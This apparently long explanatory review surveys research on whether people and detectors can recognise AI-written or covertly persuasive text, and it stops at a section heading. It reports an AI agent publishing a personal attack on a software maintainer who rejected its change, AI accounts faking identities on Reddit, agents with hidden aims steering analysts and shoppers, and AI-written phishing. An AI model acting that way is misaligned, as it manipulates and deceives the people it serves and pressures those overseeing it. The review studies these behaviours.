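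*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that readers cannot distinguish AI-generated news from human-written news, but its evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. About 98% of the items came from AI, which leaves very few human articles for comparison. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 1,054 participants who each judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but it analyses only 2,318.

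*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) is more useful because it separated true AI-written text from false. Participants recognised false text as AI-written 58.6% of the time, but true text only 44.6%. The models were old (GPT-4o and earlier), so the exact figures may no longer hold. But the pattern suggests that readers would struggle to catch something like the supplier memo by instinct, since every sentence in it was true.

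*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, April 2026) tested whether warning writers that software would scan their work for AI writing made it seem more human to readers. Its 251 judges saw pairs of opinion pieces about remote work, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and were asked, "Which one was written by a human?" All the writers had access to the same chatbot and most had pasted in much of its text, so the experiment did not test whether judges could tell human writing from AI writing. Judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

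That percentage measures how much more human the warned writers' work seemed, not how accurate the judges were. It is based on only 21 writers. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the overall figure drops to about 52%. Judges may therefore have been able to recognise unaided writing when they saw it next to a chatbot's, but the evidence for this comes from only one writer.

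### Readers who write with AI every day

Some people are far better than others at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. AI models wrote the other half, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles.

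Four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, along with about 52% of the human ones. Five who often used it for editing or copywriting flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. These five went on to judge 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong on only one, an AI article they took for human.

The researchers found the first of the five by chance in a pilot, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which suggests that their experience matters, but five people can't show how common the skill is. The group's majority vote made no false accusations in 150 human-written articles, but its true error rate on such articles could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a newspaper that checked 10,000 human-written articles a year could wrongly accuse as many as 200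 writers.

Familiarity with AI made no difference in the fake-review study, probably for two reasons. Meng and colleagues asked only how familiar people were with language models, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts worked with AI prose regularly. The reviews were also much shorter than the texts those experts read, averaging 36 words for real reviews and 66 for AI-written ones, so they contained fewer clues.

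The experts had to explain every verdict. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of explanations, usually words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, for example when an article kept listing things in threes. They also noticed quotations that sounded like the surrounding text, and endings that were vaguely optimistic. The non-experts looked at vocabulary too, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true.

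Readers cannot tell from any of these clues whether an article is slanted. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, partly because their readers seldom seemed to rely on it. Recognising AI-written text helps a reviewer decide which texts to examine more closely, but only where AI authorship is unusual enough to be informative.

### Whether the skill has kept up with newer models

To make the task harder in a later round, Russell and colleagues compiled a guidebook of the clues the experts said they used. They told o1-pro, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to write articles that avoided everything in it. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that round.

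But one of the five did much worse. This reader had caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles in an earlier round, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid the guidebook. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. The group still succeeded because its members relied on different clues, so their errors weren't strongly correlated. A company that relied on this reader alone would have gone from catching nearly all AI articles to catching few or none, and without feedback it wouldn't have known.

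O1-pro dates from December 2024, so the experts' scores may not apply to the models of late 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that software can still recognise most text from current models, so the text must still differ from human writing in some way. But those differences may be too subtle for people to see.

Developers can also remove some of the visible signs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers with graduate training in creative writing at first tended to dislike AI passages that a detector could identify. Clichés explained 16% of that effect. Once the models had further training on particular authors' books, clichés explained only about 1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study measured which passages readers preferred rather than whether they could identify the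 author, but clichés are among the signs a suspicious reader looks for.

Readers catch much AI text because nobody tries to hide it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that human raters were good at spotting AI-written survey answers, and attributed this mainly to respondents not trying to evade detection. People with a reason to deceive would presumably try harder to avoid being caught.

Even a correct suspicion can be hard to prove. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, was widely mocked for asking the AI model Claude whether an AI had written it. The writer was eventually found not to have committed misconduct. An argument about style may never be resolved, but an editor who asks about a specific fact can settle the matter with a document.

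### Emails that nobody suspects

Readers in authorship experiments know that some of the texts came from a machine because they are asked who wrote them, but recipients of ordinary messages get no such warning. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Zhu and Molnar in which people judged the sender of a message, such as an apology. When they knew that an AI had written it, they called the sender lazy and insincere. When they had no information about authorship, they judged the sender as favourably as people who believed that a human had written the whole message.

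The researchers say in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that this complete lack of scepticism surprised them. Even the near-chance results above may therefore overstate how well people detect AI writing in everyday email, because someone who could spot it when asked won't do so if it never occurs to them that AI might have been used.

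Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, let researchers test how people actually behave. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. An AI system searched the web for information about each target and wrote them a personalised message.

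| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, each of the three higher figures has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points, so the study can't establish that AI matches human experts. But the gap between generic and tailored emails is large enough to take seriously, and tailoring emails takes little effort with AI.

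A 2025 test that Reuters ran with Heiding had a lower click rate, with about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicking on emails written by commercial chatbots. This doesn't show that people had become more careful, because the emails and recipients were different and the test had no human-written emails for comparison.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of recognition. A person who doesn't click may have spotted the fraud or may have been busy. For a company, the number of people who report an email can matter more, since one report lets the security team warn everybody else. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to 50 employees and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If AI writes a different email for every employee, a report of one email may do little to protect the other 49 employees. Tailored emails could therefore weaken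 a company's defences even if individual employees were no easier to fool.

### What newspaper editors let through

Newspapers publish a good deal of AI-written text, either because editors miss it or because they approve it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through a detector made by Pangram Labs, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The rate was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

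Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, so the detector's reliability needs a check that doesn't depend on the company's word. The study includes such a check, in which the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release or in the first days after it. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms.

In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers had little chance of knowing about it. This shows that readers can no longer tell from a human byline how an article was produced. The use of AI doesn't make these articles manipulative, though, and a weather report that an AI assembled from forecasts may harm nobody.

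The errors in the articles are better evidence of what editors miss. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector rated as AI-generated and 100 that it rated as human. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. These included fabricated quotations and wrong statistics, which someone could have caught by checking. Part of the difference may be because small newspapers use more AI and probably have fewer people to check it.

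Opinion pieces are more relevant than news to the concern about influence. The detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Guest writers, including politicians and executives, wrote many of the flagged pieces, while veteran columnists hardly used AI. Most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text, so the label doesn't show whether the AI corrected punctuation or supplied the argument.

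### The freelancer who did not exist

In August 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets had removed articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. *Wired* had published her story about couples who married in the video game *Minecraft*, and *Business Insider* had run her personal essays. The articles appeared to be AI-generated, and at least some of the people in them could not be found.

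Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine *Dispatch*, was not deceived when Blanchard offered him a feature about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that trained people to investigate deaths. He looked for the town and found no sign that it existed. *Wired* later admitted that it had not properly fact-checked its own article. The magazine's suspicions grew when the writer wouldn't accept payment in the usual way.

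The prose had satisfied professional editors at several outlets. A nonexistent town and a strange request about money gave the writer away, and an editor could notice both without being able to recognise machine-written sentences. The same checks would have exposed a human who had made everything up, but not a real freelancer who had written a one-sided article about a real town.

### What Reddit's moderators and systems noticed

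The unauthorised Reddit experiment described earlier took place on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor.

The volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025. The researchers also reported in their draft paper that no user had raised the concern that an AI might be writing the comments. But some users may have suspected this and not said so, since the forum's rules discourage them from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith.

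Reddit itself did better than the moderators, and its chief legal officer said afterwards that the company had detected many of the fake accounts. A platform can see how accounts sign up, connect and behave over time, while a moderator mostly sees comments. But a platform can remove an account for suspicious behaviour without understanding what the account is doing, and nobody at Reddit appears to have told the moderators that an experiment was under way.

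### Writers who adopt the assistant's opinion

Anyone investigating the Reddit or Blanchard case could in principle have found a deception, but there may be no deceiver to find when an AI assistant influences an honest writer.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the finished texts. Writers with a biased assistant were twice as likely to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

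Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. As mentioned earlier, warnings about the bias did not reduce its effect on people's views. Participants' texts also moved toward the assistant's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

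Suppose a purchasing officer writes the supplier memo herself, and her AI assistant keeps completing her sentences with points in favour of Alder, such as its punctual deliveries and nearby warehouse. She accepts some suggestions, rewrites others and ends up believing that Alder is the better choice. If the manager asks whether she wrote the memo and stands by it, she will honestly answer yes, and she may defend it with arguments of her own.

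Most of an editor's usual methods, such as questioning the writer's motives, asking for notes or looking for signs of machine prose, won't help here because this writer has no hidden motive and typed much of the text. Russell and colleagues' results with expert readers aren't very reassuring either, because the AI articles those readers judged came entirely from a model. An editor who opened the two bids would still find the freight charge.

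The experiments don't show how long such changes of opinion last. They used assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased, and they dealt with social questions rather than work. A purchasing officer might correct her opinion by checking her files, though she may start with weaker views. If everyone in an organisation uses the same assistant, the manager's notes may have the same bias, in which case agreement between the officer and the manager would be poor evidence that either is right.

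### Maintainers who refused

In some cases from open-source software, a gatekeeper did not give in. Volunteers called maintainers look after each project. Anyone may propose a change to the code, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it.

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him personally and accused him of gatekeeping, but he did not back down. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a more dangerous case, in which an open-source maintainer refused malicious code despite pressure from fake identities to accept it.

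The agent's website identified it as an AI, and the project had reserved the task for human contributors, so Shambaugh could apply a simple rule without having to detect anything in the agent's writing. The rule would have been much less useful against an agent that posed as a person.

Both maintainers also had advantages that most readers of emails and articles lack. If they did nothing, the code stayed as it was, so an attacker had to persuade them to approve a change. They could read the proposed change line by line and test it, and praise or abuse from strangers would not alter what it did. The manager's position is harder because her company needs a supplier, so she can't keep saying no.

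The pressure was also visible. A hostile blog post or a crowd of insistent strangers can wear a volunteer down, but it shows that somebody badly wants a particular answer. The supplier memo gives no such sign. Two refusals don't show how often gatekeepers resist, since a maintainer who accepts well-disguised malicious code may have no incident to report.

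## Whether people notice that a decision has been steered

The maintainers could see that somebody was pressing them for an answer. An expert working through a problem with a helpful assistant gets no such signal, and she normally assumes that the important decisions are still hers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and recommend. Researchers at the company tested this assumption by choosing the agent's opinions at random and counting how often experts ended up sharing them.

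### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative. All had experience in causal inference, which means working out from data what caused what. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much the programme raised productivity and then recommend whether to expand or end it.

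Along the way, they made four choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists several of these pairs, and the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
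| Weighting | Two ways of weighting the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | All farms in the cooperative, or only those in the programme | 81% |

A levels adjustment compares the productivity of the two groups of farms after allowing for known differences between them, while difference-in-differences compares how much each group improved over time.

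Choices like these can decide the outcome. Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 3%. Yield relative to costs then rises by only about 2%. The cooperative's threshold for the productivity gain was 3–4%, so the programme would pass on the first measure and fail on the second, although nobody had made a mistake.

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, never to misstate the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported a different option. Another coin flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know about any of this.

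Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% without its influence. Some would have picked that option anyway, so the agent changed fewer than 86% of the choices. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent preferred it than when the agent preferred the other one. If 72% of choices followed the agent and the other 28% would have been the same regardless, half of that 28% would match the agent's preference by chance, which adds 14% to the 72% for a total of 86%.

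Analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the opposite one, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 60% figure is probably based on a couple of dozen choices, because analysts had rarely taken a position before the agent spoke, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

### How the agent won

The agent steered the analysts' decisions without tricks. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing", 2026) reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and that analysts often didn't ask. In 39% of the choices, they neither took a position nor requested alternatives.

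In 77% of the choices, the agent also stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Somebody who names a figure early in a meeting can have the same effect.

This helps explain why the agent influenced the analysts so much more than the covert chatbot influenced people in the eight-week political experiment. The chatbot argued against opinions people already held, while the analysts had to make a choice and most had no existing opinion to defend.

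### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately but said much less about where those decisions had come from. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

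The 15% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the analysts were unaware of Claude's influence. People who justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying who suggested them, just as an analyst who learned an argument from a textbook wouldn't name the textbook. Some of the other 85% may have known that the argument came from Claude. The analysts also had little reason to suspect that a coin flip had determined Claude's opinion, since few people expect software to give opinions at random.

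The agent influenced analysts who called the recommendation mainly their own about as much as those who said the agent had played the leading role. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were also as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. If a company tried to find steered decisions by asking its analysts whether a decision felt like theirs, it would get nearly the same answers from those the agent had swayed most as from those it had swayed least, and the question would have an AUROC not far from 50%, which is chance.

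### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on that 18-point gap is roughly 27 points.

TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports p-values of 0.037 for the unadjusted comparison and 0.069 for the main one, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above 0.05. The direct effect may well be real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

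The researchers suggest that the analysts were harder to sway by this stage because they had their own results and the cooperative's threshold to go by. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced those results. The four coin flips on the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, meaning they had not planned it in advance, so it needs repeating on new data before anyone relies on the 82%.

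If the finding holds, a reviewer who looks only for pressure on the final decision would miss steering that happens earlier. In the supplier case, an assistant could suggest early on that the company compare bids by unit price, and the manager would choose Alder herself without the assistant recommending it.

### Persuaded, compliant or manipulated

The 86% can be read charitably. As TecnoAndroid points out, people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. An analyst with no preference between two reasonable measures needs some reason to pick one, and the agent gave her a good one. If a colleague had made the same argument, nobody would call it manipulation. On this reading, the experiment shows that experts without a settled view are open to argument, which is hardly a defect, and there was no error for a reviewer to catch.

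But the same analysts would mostly have accepted the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way. Their approval is therefore weak evidence of which option was better, even if each of them reasoned well. Organisations usually treat an expert's signature as evidence of an independent judgement, but even on the charitable reading, these analysts' signatures don't provide that evidence.

Agreement between experts loses value for the same reason. Two analysts who each pick one of two options at random agree half the time. If both use agents that favour the same option, and each follows the agent 86% of the time, they agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

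On the less charitable reading, the agent presented its material selectively. It could have argued for the other option but seldom did, much as the assistant in the supplier case left out the freight charge. It also had an aim the analysts did not know about, so this was covert influence as defined at the start. Whether it was also manipulation depends on whether a one-sided but honest case exploits a person's reasoning. The test in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is whether the influence is likely to damage the independence or quality of the decision. The quality probably did not suffer, since both options were sound, but the independence did.

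The supplier memo is a clearer case because Birch was cheaper. The experiment can't show how often the analysts would have followed the agent to a plainly worse option. They might have noticed that the option was worse, and the agent had instructions to back down when the data contradicted it.

Another possibility is that the analysts went along with the agent without being convinced. They had a task to finish, both options looked fine, and accepting the suggestion saved time. Herdagdelen and colleagues say they can't distinguish this from persuasion. Analysts who went along might have known they were doing so, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of hidden influence and stronger evidence of how little effort people put into choices that seem not to matter.

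One preregistered measure tested whether the agent's preference led analysts to recommend something that didn't fit their own estimate, which would be hard to explain as accepting a good argument. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

### How far the result carries over

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, so everyday influence may be weaker. They used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. But the effect on the four choices was 72 points, so it is hard to see how the late registration could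 have changed the main finding.

An agent without hidden instructions isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary users would therefore tend to hear the same preferences from it, perhaps less forcefully. Nobody would see the influence, because there would be no comparison group whose agent argued for the opposite. If most analysts then chose the agent's options, their agreement would look like professional consensus.

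Working without an agent has its own risks. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, another 11 analysts chose to do the task alone. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The agent may not explain the difference, because these 11 were self-selected and less experienced on average. But a company that banned agents to keep its analysts independent might find that they make more mistakes on their own.

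### Sponsored books and hidden advertisements

The analysts' agent had nothing to gain from their choices, but a shopping assistant may earn money from what a shopper chooses, so its aim can conflict with the shopper's interests.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers at Princeton University let 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that gave the sponsored books better positions. Others talked to an AI model that had been instructed to promote the sponsored books.

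Of the people using the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance, compared with 61.2% of those using the persuasive AI. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books can't have been better on average than the rest, and the difference came from how the AI presented them.

Most participants didn't detect any promotion. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% detected it. Labelling the books as "sponsored" did not significantly reduce the AI's influence, so recognizing an advertisement does not seem to be enough to resist it. However, choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people who get a decent novel have little reason to question how they chose it. They may be more careful when spending their own or their employer's money.

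Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, divided 179 people among a chatbot without advertisements, one that worked personalised advertisements into its answers without labelling them, and one that labelled them. Participants had trouble detecting the advertisements, and rated the answers from the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

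These users were satisfied only while they didn't know about the promotion. This matters for the dispute over definitions because it is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence. It also weakens the argument that satisfied users have no complaint about hidden promotion.

### Harmful options and wrong answers

*Human Decision-Making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could steer people toward harmful options, whereas both options in the analyst experiment were sound and the sponsored books were not bad choices. The 233 participants discussed financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict, with one of three agents. One agent was neutral, one had a hidden aim, and one had the same kind of hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics to use.

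| Agent | Shifted toward a harmful option, financial decisions | Shifted toward a harmful option, emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

More than a third of the neutral agent's group moved toward a harmful financial option without being pushed, which means the hidden aim accounts for about 27 of the 62 percentage points. Psychological tactics had no measurable further effect, so a reviewer who had learned to recognise a list of them would have been looking for the wrong thing. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and a change in people's preferences doesn't show whether they felt pushed, so this is better evidence that people can be steered than that they don't notice.

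In five experiments released in July 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions. Participants could always say that they didn't know. Some saw a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion, and others saw none. According to TecnoAndroid, those who saw a suggestion were far less likely to admit that they didn't know. They were about a third as accurate as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident in their answers.

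Confidence is a useful but indirect measure of awareness, because participants who sensed that something was wrong with the suggestions should have become less sure of themselves. Paying participants for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

The experiment is also somewhat unfair to the participants, because an assistant that is usually right deserves some trust, and someone who can't answer a question may sensibly take its word. Worryingly, though, people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" treated the suggestion as their own knowledge. A manager who doesn't know which supplier is better is in the same position, although she has the bids to compare.

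### Why introspection is a poor detector

People tend to judge whether an AI has influenced them by whether they feel influenced. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a colleague who did not feel "beholden to the comments" an AI had given. The writer wondered how anyone could be sure of that, but admitted to relying on the same feeling when asking AI about the tone of a sensitive email.

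The classic evidence against this test comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Yet 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position. When asked directly whether it could have affected them, nearly all said no.

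Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they work out an explanation as an outsider would, by thinking of something that could plausibly lead to such a choice. People find a finer knit a plausible reason to prefer a stocking, but not its position on the right. Their explanations are therefore correct when the real cause happens to be plausible, but wrong when it is something they don't regard as a reason.

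An analyst who asks herself why she measured yield per hectare will likewise find a plausible reason in the agent's argument for it. The argument is sound, so it explains her choice well. It doesn't occur to her that the agent also influenced her choice by making that argument first and making no case for the alternative.

The parallel is imperfect because nobody told the shoppers that the stockings on the right were better, whereas the agent's argument was on the analyst's screen and she could have named it. Psychologists including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in 1980, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that people can report fairly well on whatever they are attending to at the time. An analyst who thought aloud while she worked might have said that Claude preferred yield per hectare and that this was good enough for her. But the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study gave their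 justifications after the task, when such details are easier to forget.

Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students inspect a house and estimate its value. The researchers gave everyone the same thick packet of information but varied the listing price. A valuer is supposed to judge a house independently of its listing price.

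When the listing price was $65,900, the estate agents valued the house at $67,811 on average. When it was $83,900, they valued it at $75,190. Their valuations therefore rose by $7,379, about 41% of the $18,000 difference in listing price. For the students, the figure was about 48%. Although the agents were anchored slightly less than the students, they were also less aware of it. They denied that the listing price had affected them, whereas the students were more willing to admit it.

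The estate agents had reason to be confident, because they knew which features make a house valuable and could point to them. Each could have written a convincing report supporting either figure. An analyst with good statistical training can also write a convincing case for either measure of yield, which may be why reading her justification helps a reviewer so little.

Even a very honest person may also find no trace of the influence through introspection. Each shopper saw the stockings in one arrangement, each estate agent saw one listing price and each analyst heard one side of each argument. The influence was the difference between what they chose and what they would have chosen otherwise, and none of them could observe that other choice.

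## Whether software can detect manipulative text

If people cannot tell by introspection that a text has steered them, software might flag it. A program can apply the same standard to every email a company receives. But people first have to give it examples of manipulation, and they often disagree about which texts are manipulative.

### How a detector is built

Developers usually build a detector in four steps:

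1. They collect texts, including some that they expect to be manipulative.
2. Annotators read each text and label it, often by technique, such as shaming or intimidation.
3. The developers train a model on part of the collection until its verdicts match the labels. Alternatively, they skip the training and simply ask a large language model for a verdict, which is called zero-shot detection.
4. They test the detector on labelled texts that were not in the training data, ideally on other topics and by other writers.

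The last step, testing on new texts, guards against a detector that has learned the wrong thing. If every manipulative email in the training data mentioned a parcel, the detector could do very well on similar emails by flagging the word "parcel". But this testing doesn't protect against bad labels. If the annotators overlooked a kind of manipulation, the detector will probably miss it too, and the test will count the miss as correct.

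### Annotators who disagree

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early dataset of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, shows how often people disagree about manipulation. Three students judged whether each dialogue contained mental manipulation, defined as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit.

All three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues, or 73%. In the other 27%, one disagreed with the other two, so across all the dialogues, two students picked at random would have given different answers about 18% of the time. Some of their agreement was due to chance, which researchers correct for with a statistic called kappa. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The students' kappa was 0.596. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and had expected it because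 the judgement is so subjective.

Later datasets use more realistic material, but annotators still disagree. *CLAIM* (2025) uses courtroom dialogues. On a sample of 100, kappa was 0.68 for whether anyone was manipulating and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses conversations from reality shows because films follow tropes that may not reflect everyday life. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos. It filters out low-quality labels and includes a stricter subset of dialogues on which all the annotators agreed.

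Removing disputed examples gives a detector cleaner labels to learn from, but it also makes the test easier. The disputed examples are probably the subtle ones, so a good score on the rest is weak evidence that the detector would work on texts like the supplier memo.

People agree much more when the definition is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Two raters looked for specific tactics, such as ignoring the user's wish to leave, and their agreement for each app was between 0.91 and 1 on a similar scale. They also knew what the user wanted, which made pressure to stay easy to recognise. A company might therefore do better with a detector for one named tactic than with one for manipulation in general, although the narrower detector would miss all other tactics.

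### Open and subtle persuasion

AI persuasion can be easier or harder to detect than human persuasion, depending on how the AI writes. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) uses human texts that earlier annotators had labelled as persuasive, taken from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on r/changemyview. Four AI models paraphrased each text, made it more persuasive, made its persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect", or wrote a new version freely from a short factual summary.

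The resulting benchmark, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The same four models also served as zero-shot detectors. The table gives their scores on the English texts based on news articles.

| Detector | Human text | AI text, subtle | AI text, intensified | AI text, written freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
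| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so if a program flagged everything, its hit rate would be 100%, half of its flags would be correct, and it would score 0.67.

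Across all the English texts, scores averaged 9.75% higher for freely written AI persuasion than for human persuasion, and 20.42% lower for subtle AI persuasion. The other five languages showed the same pattern. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on freely written texts in those languages, but between 0.42 and 0.46 on subtle ones.

The detectors were not very good at detecting human persuasion either. On arguments from r/changemyview they scored between 0.62 and 0.67, about what a detector would get by flagging everything. One likely reason is that nearly every comment on that forum argues for something, including those labelled as not persuasive.

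The subtle versions used "might" more often and relied more on plain statements than on exclamations or rhetorical questions. An editor would normally welcome those changes as signs of balance, and the supplier memo already reads that way.

The benchmark measures persuasion, which includes honest argument, so a detector with a perfect score would still not tell a manipulative memo from an honest one. Modzelewski and colleagues also didn't test whether the subtle versions still changed readers' minds. If those versions were much less persuasive, missing them matters less. The detectors are older models not specifically trained for the task, and newer or trained ones might do better.

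### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

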